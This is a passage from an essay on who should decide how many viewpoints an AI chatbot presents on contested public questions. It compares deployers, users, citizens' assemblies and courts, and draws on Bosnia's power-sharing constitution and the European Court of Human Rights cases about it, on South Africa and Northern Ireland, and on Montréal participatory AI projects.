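But these organisations often want a particular result. If the city's leaders favour Y, they can choose two groups that support it and announce that every group does. This is a conflict of interest. The hospital in Bao and colleagues' example would have one too, because it would be deciding whether the contractor it suspects has a legitimate stake.

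Deployers should keep some of the decision because they know the setting, but they should have to publish the population, the criterion and the method before voting starts. This would stop the city from picking the number after seeing which one helps Y. The city could still choose a criterion that it expects to favour Y, so somebody without a stake in the result should approve the plan.

### Users, within limits

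Users have the most direct claim to set the number for answers that only they will read. People may choose their own newspapers, so it seems reasonable to let them choose how many perspectives a chatbot gives them. Kirk and colleagues list autonomy among the benefits of personalisation, along with respect for different values and less dominance by a single culture.

One objection to letting users choose is that others write the options. Someone offered only a liberal and a conservative setting can't ask for a view that fits neither. Letting users describe the perspective they want helps, but they can't request a view they have never heard of. Personalisation can also take effort, and Kirk and colleagues worry that most of it would fall to minorities, whom the defaults serve worst. If the system instead infers users' views from similar people, it categorises them without their consent.

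The other objection is that one person's settings can affect other people. Someone who sees only one side of a dispute still votes, raises children and serves on juries. Kirk and colleagues warn that personalised models could deepen polarisation in this way. They propose limits at three levels:

1. Law forbids some outputs altogether, such as incitement to genocide.
2. Within the law, developers and other organisations set limits of their own, which may differ. One company might allow far-left and far-right versions of its model while another allows only centrist ones.
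3. Users control whatever remains.

No level can override the one above it. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), an earlier version of the work, separates restrictions on what a model may do from requirements it must meet. One such requirement is that a model should present multiple viewpoints on contentious topics such as legalising cannabis. An organisation could therefore set a minimum number of viewpoints and let users ask for more.

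The framework specifies who can overrule whom, but it leaves the organisations in the middle with most of the power over which views to include. The 2023 version states that it doesn't specify the principles for assigning restrictions to levels. It also notes that anyone with enough skill and computing power can run an openly released model outside these arrangements. Users' control also can't settle shared rules, such as whether the city adopts Y.

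### Citizens' assemblies

A randomly selected citizens' assembly is an attractive way to set shared rules. The people who will live with a rule have a good claim to decide it, but most have no time to study the statistics of opinion groups. An assembly can spend several weekends on the question and reach a decision that the wider public may accept as its own.

Critics can point out that organisers have to divide the population into groups before they can fill an assembly's seats. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, which considered abortion among other subjects, had 99 members and a chair. The organisers matched the members to the population by age, sex, region and social class. If they had also balanced members' views on abortion, they would have had to decide what the main views were and how many seats each deserved.

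A simple lottery avoids this, but it may leave out small groups. In an assembly of 100, a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population has a 37 per cent chance of getting no seats. Most people invited also decline, so those who accept may not be typical of the population. Organisers use categories such as age and class partly to correct for that.

The circularity is less damaging than it first appears, because the initial choice of groups influences the result but doesn't dictate it. An assembly whose seats are allocated by age and region can still decide that neither matters for the chatbot and recognise groups based on opinion instead. It can also recommend a different way of choosing its successor.

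Discussion may also change how many viewpoints there are to count. In the doctoral thesis *The urban right to AI*, Rashid Mushkani (2026) describes asking Montréal residents to rate photographs of streets before and after talking in small groups. They agreed more about features they could see than about whether a street was inclusive. Discussion brought them closer on some criteria but did not remove the disagreement. An assembly might therefore end up with fewer viewpoints than a survey of its members would have found beforehand. If the public has not had the same discussion, the survey better describes its current opinions, while the assembly better indicates what people would think after hearing one another.

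### The groups themselves

All the candidates so far would place people in groups from outside. Letting people define their own groups is attractive because they can usually describe their commitments more accurately than an algorithm can, and because a wrong label can be insulting. Bloc C's members may be the only people who can explain that their objection to Y is religious rather than political.

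Still, if every recognised group gets equal weight or a veto, groups have a reason to split. Letting groups define themselves also leaves open who speaks for each one. A group's leaders may gain from exaggerating how united it is. People who are poorly organised or uninterested in politics may never form a group.

One reply is to let a group's members define its identity by writing and correcting the description of their position, while a common rule determines when the group counts and how much. Bloc C would then control how the chatbot explains the bloc's objection, but would have to meet the same minimum size as every other group.

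### Legislators and courts

A small minority can lose every vote and every commercial argument, so it may need rights that a majority can't remove. Legislators and courts can offer protection that developers and assemblies can't offer on their own, because legislators can bind all developers at once and courts can hear a complaint from a single person.

A government with power over which views a chatbot must present could use that power against its opponents. Even a neutral-sounding duty can interfere with speech. Starting in 1949, the US Federal Communications Commission's fairness doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and give contrasting views. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1969, partly because broadcast frequencies were scarce. Five years later it struck down a Florida law that forced newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. The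 commission abandoned the fairness doctrine in 1987, arguing that it led stations to avoid controversy.

The fairness doctrine set no number of views and left broadcasters considerable discretion, so a law that fixed the number would be more intrusive. But legislators can forbid discriminatory exclusions, provide an appeal and require companies to disclose their criterion for including views, without choosing any viewpoints. These rules answer much of the objection about state power, though officials would still have some influence through which cases they pursued.

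The objections to each candidate apply mainly to some of the five decisions, so it makes sense to divide the decisions among the candidates. In the city's case, the law could guarantee disclosure and appeals. An assembly could choose the population, the criterion and the permitted range, and technical staff could calculate the number. The groups could correct descriptions of their views, and each user could decide how much detail to read. A private company has less reason to let an assembly make the final decision about a chatbot that people are free not to use, but it could ask one to recommend a criterion and publicly explain why if it rejected the advice.

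### Bosnia's three peoples

Power-sharing constitutions are a hard case for this division because they sometimes write the groups and their number into law. The 1995 Dayton Peace Agreement, which ended the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina, included a constitution that named Bosniacs, Croats and Serbs as the three "constituent peoples". The European Court of Human Rights described the arrangement in *Case of Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009). The presidency has one member from each people, and the House of Peoples, the second chamber of parliament, has five delegates from each. If most of one people's delegates declare that a proposal threatens that people's vital interests, the proposal needs a majority of each people's delegates to pass. The city's rule for adopting statements works much the same way.

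Everyone else is classed as "others", which includes members of smaller minorities and people who declare no affiliation, for instance because their parents came from different peoples. They made up just under 4 per cent of the population in the 2013 census. They could vote, but they couldn't stand for the presidency or the House of Peoples.

Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, had both held prominent public positions, and they challenged this exclusion. The government replied that the constitution had brought peace after one of the most destructive conflicts in recent European history, and that it was too early for a different system. The Court ruled for the two men in December 2009. It found a violation of the ban on discrimination in connection with the right to free elections, as Bardutzky notes in *The Strasbourg Court on the Dayton Constitution*. It also found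 the rules for the presidency discriminatory.

The Court accepted that the arrangement had aimed to restore peace, but held that this aim no longer justified excluding others completely, because power could be shared without doing so. Judge Giovanni Bonello dissented, arguing that the Court should not make a state dismantle a system that had kept the peace.

The judgment didn't specify how many groups Bosnia should recognise. Adding a fourth seat for "others" would end their total exclusion, but it would group together Roma, Jews and people who reject ethnic labels, who may have little in common. In 2006 the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, had suggested that parliament could elect a three-person slate with no more than one member from each of the three peoples or from the "others". No group would be guaranteed a seat, so a Roma candidate could serve,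 but one of the three peoples might go without.

Later cases concerned other effects of the same partition. In 2014 the Court ruled for Azra Zornić, who couldn't stand because she declared herself simply a citizen of Bosnia and Herzegovina. In 2016 it ruled for Ilijaz Pilav, who belonged to a recognised group, the Bosniacs, but couldn't run for the presidency because he lived in Republika Srpska, the part of the country that elects the Serb member. Bosnia's Constitutional Court had rejected his complaint ten years earlier because it found that the country's situation justified the restriction for the time being.

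Slaven Kovačević complained as a voter that the rules had kept him from voting for the candidates of his choice in 2022, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Publication of the complete text of the judgment concerning Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025). He wanted to support the candidates closest to his political views, whatever their ethnicity (Strasbourg Observers, 2025). A chamber of the Court ruled for him in 2023, but in June 2025 the Grand Chamber declared the case inadmissible because he had abused the right to apply and was not a victim of the alleged discrimination. The Grand Chamber therefore didn't decide whether voters have a right to vote for the candidates of their choice, and it left the earlier judgments about candidates in place.

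Bosnia also shows how a number can outlast the reasons for it. The mediators at Dayton knew that the ethnic rules probably conflicted with human rights, but reluctantly accepted them because some of the warring parties insisted. They added a clause giving European human rights law priority so that the rules could eventually be phased out, but set no deadline. In 2008 the European Union made reform a priority for the next one to two years, but the rules still applied in 2022. The Office of the High Representative, which oversees the civilian side of the peace agreement, condemned the situation in *Authorities must end shameful and severe violation of the principle of equality*. Any amendment needs the approval of the House of Peoples, whose members owe their seats to the existing rules.

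The case for fixed groups was unusually strong in 1995 because the parties might have kept fighting without a guarantee. AI developers rarely have such a reason. Exclusion also usually does less harm in AI, because users can find a missing view elsewhere, whereas Sejdić and Finci had no alternative to the presidency they were barred from seeking. Residents who have to use a government chatbot are in a position closer to theirs.

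### Groups fixed in advance and groups that form themselves

The political scientist Arend Lijphart distinguished power-sharing systems that name their groups in advance from those that let groups define themselves. South Africa's 1993 interim constitution is of the second type. It entitled any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly to a share of cabinet posts. Three parties qualified after the 1994 election. That is the same number as in Bosnia, but in South Africa it depended on votes and a published threshold, so a different election could have produced two or five.

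Northern Ireland combines the two approaches. Parties receive most ministries according to their seats, whatever they stand for. But members of the Assembly also register as unionist, nationalist or other, and some votes require enough support from both unionists and nationalists. In 2001, electing a First Minister required a majority of all members voting, a majority of unionists and a majority of nationalists. Three members of the Alliance Party, which rejects both labels, temporarily registered as unionists that year to help supply the unionist majority. As "other", they would have counted only towards the overall majority.

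AI developers face the same choice. A developer who trains models to answer as Democrats, Republicans or college graduates has named the groups in advance, while Polis forms groups from participants' votes. Groups formed from votes still depend on earlier decisions, including which statements people vote on and how large a group must be. This method also works badly for minorities too small or scattered to reach the minimum size.

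For most contested questions, grouping people by their votes, under a published threshold, seems a better default than naming the groups in advance. Groups formed this way can include views that nobody expected, and they don't assume that everyone with the same ethnicity or religion thinks alike. A developer should add a named group when it has a specific reason to think the votes will miss that group, such as when a rule would mainly affect disabled people and few of them took part. Naming a group ensures that its interests are considered, but someone still has to ask its members what they think.

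### Proposals and what people have tried

Four safeguards could make the number easier to challenge: publishing results for several numbers of groups, recording dissent, letting people contest their group, and reviewing the number on a schedule. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) develops versions of most of them. It proposes that cities keep a "value register", a public record of which judgments residents share closely enough to use as benchmarks and which remain contested. A standing panel of participants would update the register and could recommend pausing a system. Elected councillors would authorise changes in the system's use, and residents could complain and appeal to an independent body.

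Publishing several results would be easy for the city. Officials might still quote whichever result they liked, so the city would also need to say in advance how it would decide when the results conflicted, as they do for Y. If the city required a statement to pass at every number of groups, the outcome may depend only on the highest number in the permitted range. When the three groups come from splitting one of the two, any statement with a majority in all three also has a majority in both of the original groups, so the two-group test excludes nothing more.

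Mushkani's Montréal project tried something similar. It trained a model to predict how residents would rate streets on four criteria, and reported scores for six self-identified groups as well as overall scores. The model accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in held-out ratings. But only 12 people supplied the ratings, so this was evidence that the model had learned their judgments, not that it represented Montréal. Mushkani warns that broad categories like these six groups can make groups seem more real and uniform than they are.

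The project tested recorded dissent more directly in a workshop. 25 residents compared an image generator's pictures of public spaces with those from a version trained on local preferences, and they could choose neither.

| Choice | Comparisons | Share of all | Share when someone chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained version | 700 | 33% | 70% |
| Original version | 300 | 14% | 30% |
| Neutral | 1,100 | 52% | not counted |

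More than half of the comparisons produced no preference, so reporting only the choices would overstate residents' preference for the trained version. Mushkani treats a high neutral share as a reason to review a system or narrow its use. However, the training left out neutral answers and reduced the rest to majority choices, so the model didn't learn from residents' indecision.

Letting people contest their group is harder to do safely. Suppose ten members of bloc A who support Y insist they belong in bloc C. Bloc C would then have 20 members, 11 of them supporting Y, and the city would adopt Y with majorities in all three groups. Bosnia has had a related dispute. Its constitution lets people declare their own ethnic affiliation, and voters in the Federation may choose either a Bosniac or a Croat candidate for the presidency. Željko Komšić has repeatedly won the Croat seat with strong support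 in mainly Bosniac areas, and many Croat politicians say he doesn't represent their people.

A city could reduce this risk by letting people leave a group or correct its description immediately, but making them wait until the next decision to join another group. It could also record how many people reject their assigned group, which would help show whether the partition makes sense. Polis shows participants where they fall on its map but gives them no procedure for disputing their placement.

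In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) distinguishes being consulted from having a defined right to decide, a power to pause or veto, or an appeal to a named person who must respond. He calls a system pluralistic in its outcomes if it offers diverse answers, but pluralistic in its procedures only if affected people have authority over matters such as its categories and how it combines their judgments. By that standard, asking bloc C for its opinion of Y would be consultation, while letting bloc C require a review of the two-group partition would give it some authority. Published evidence from the Montréal cases shows that residents helped create the criteria, but their long-term power over publication and revision is partial or unknown.

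Scheduled review would address what went wrong in Bosnia. South Africa's interim constitution set its power-sharing cabinet to end by 1999, so keeping it would have required a new decision. Mushkani similarly wants cities to decide periodically whether to renew, revise or retire a system, with earlier reviews if complaints cluster or the data change. But if reviews are too frequent, officials can keep redrawing the groups until they like the result. Miller argues that democracies also need a fairly stable membership to make coherent decisions over time. The city could avoid both problems by fixing the interval in advance, perhaps at two years, and naming the few events that would justify an earlier review.

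Nobody has yet shown that the full set of safeguards leads to better decisions. Mushkani says his audit framework has not been validated, and he proposes having independent auditors apply it to other people's systems and tracking what changes. A city could run a simpler test by giving some consultations an appeals procedure and others none, then comparing how many errors were corrected in each group and whether people on the losing side thought the process was fair.
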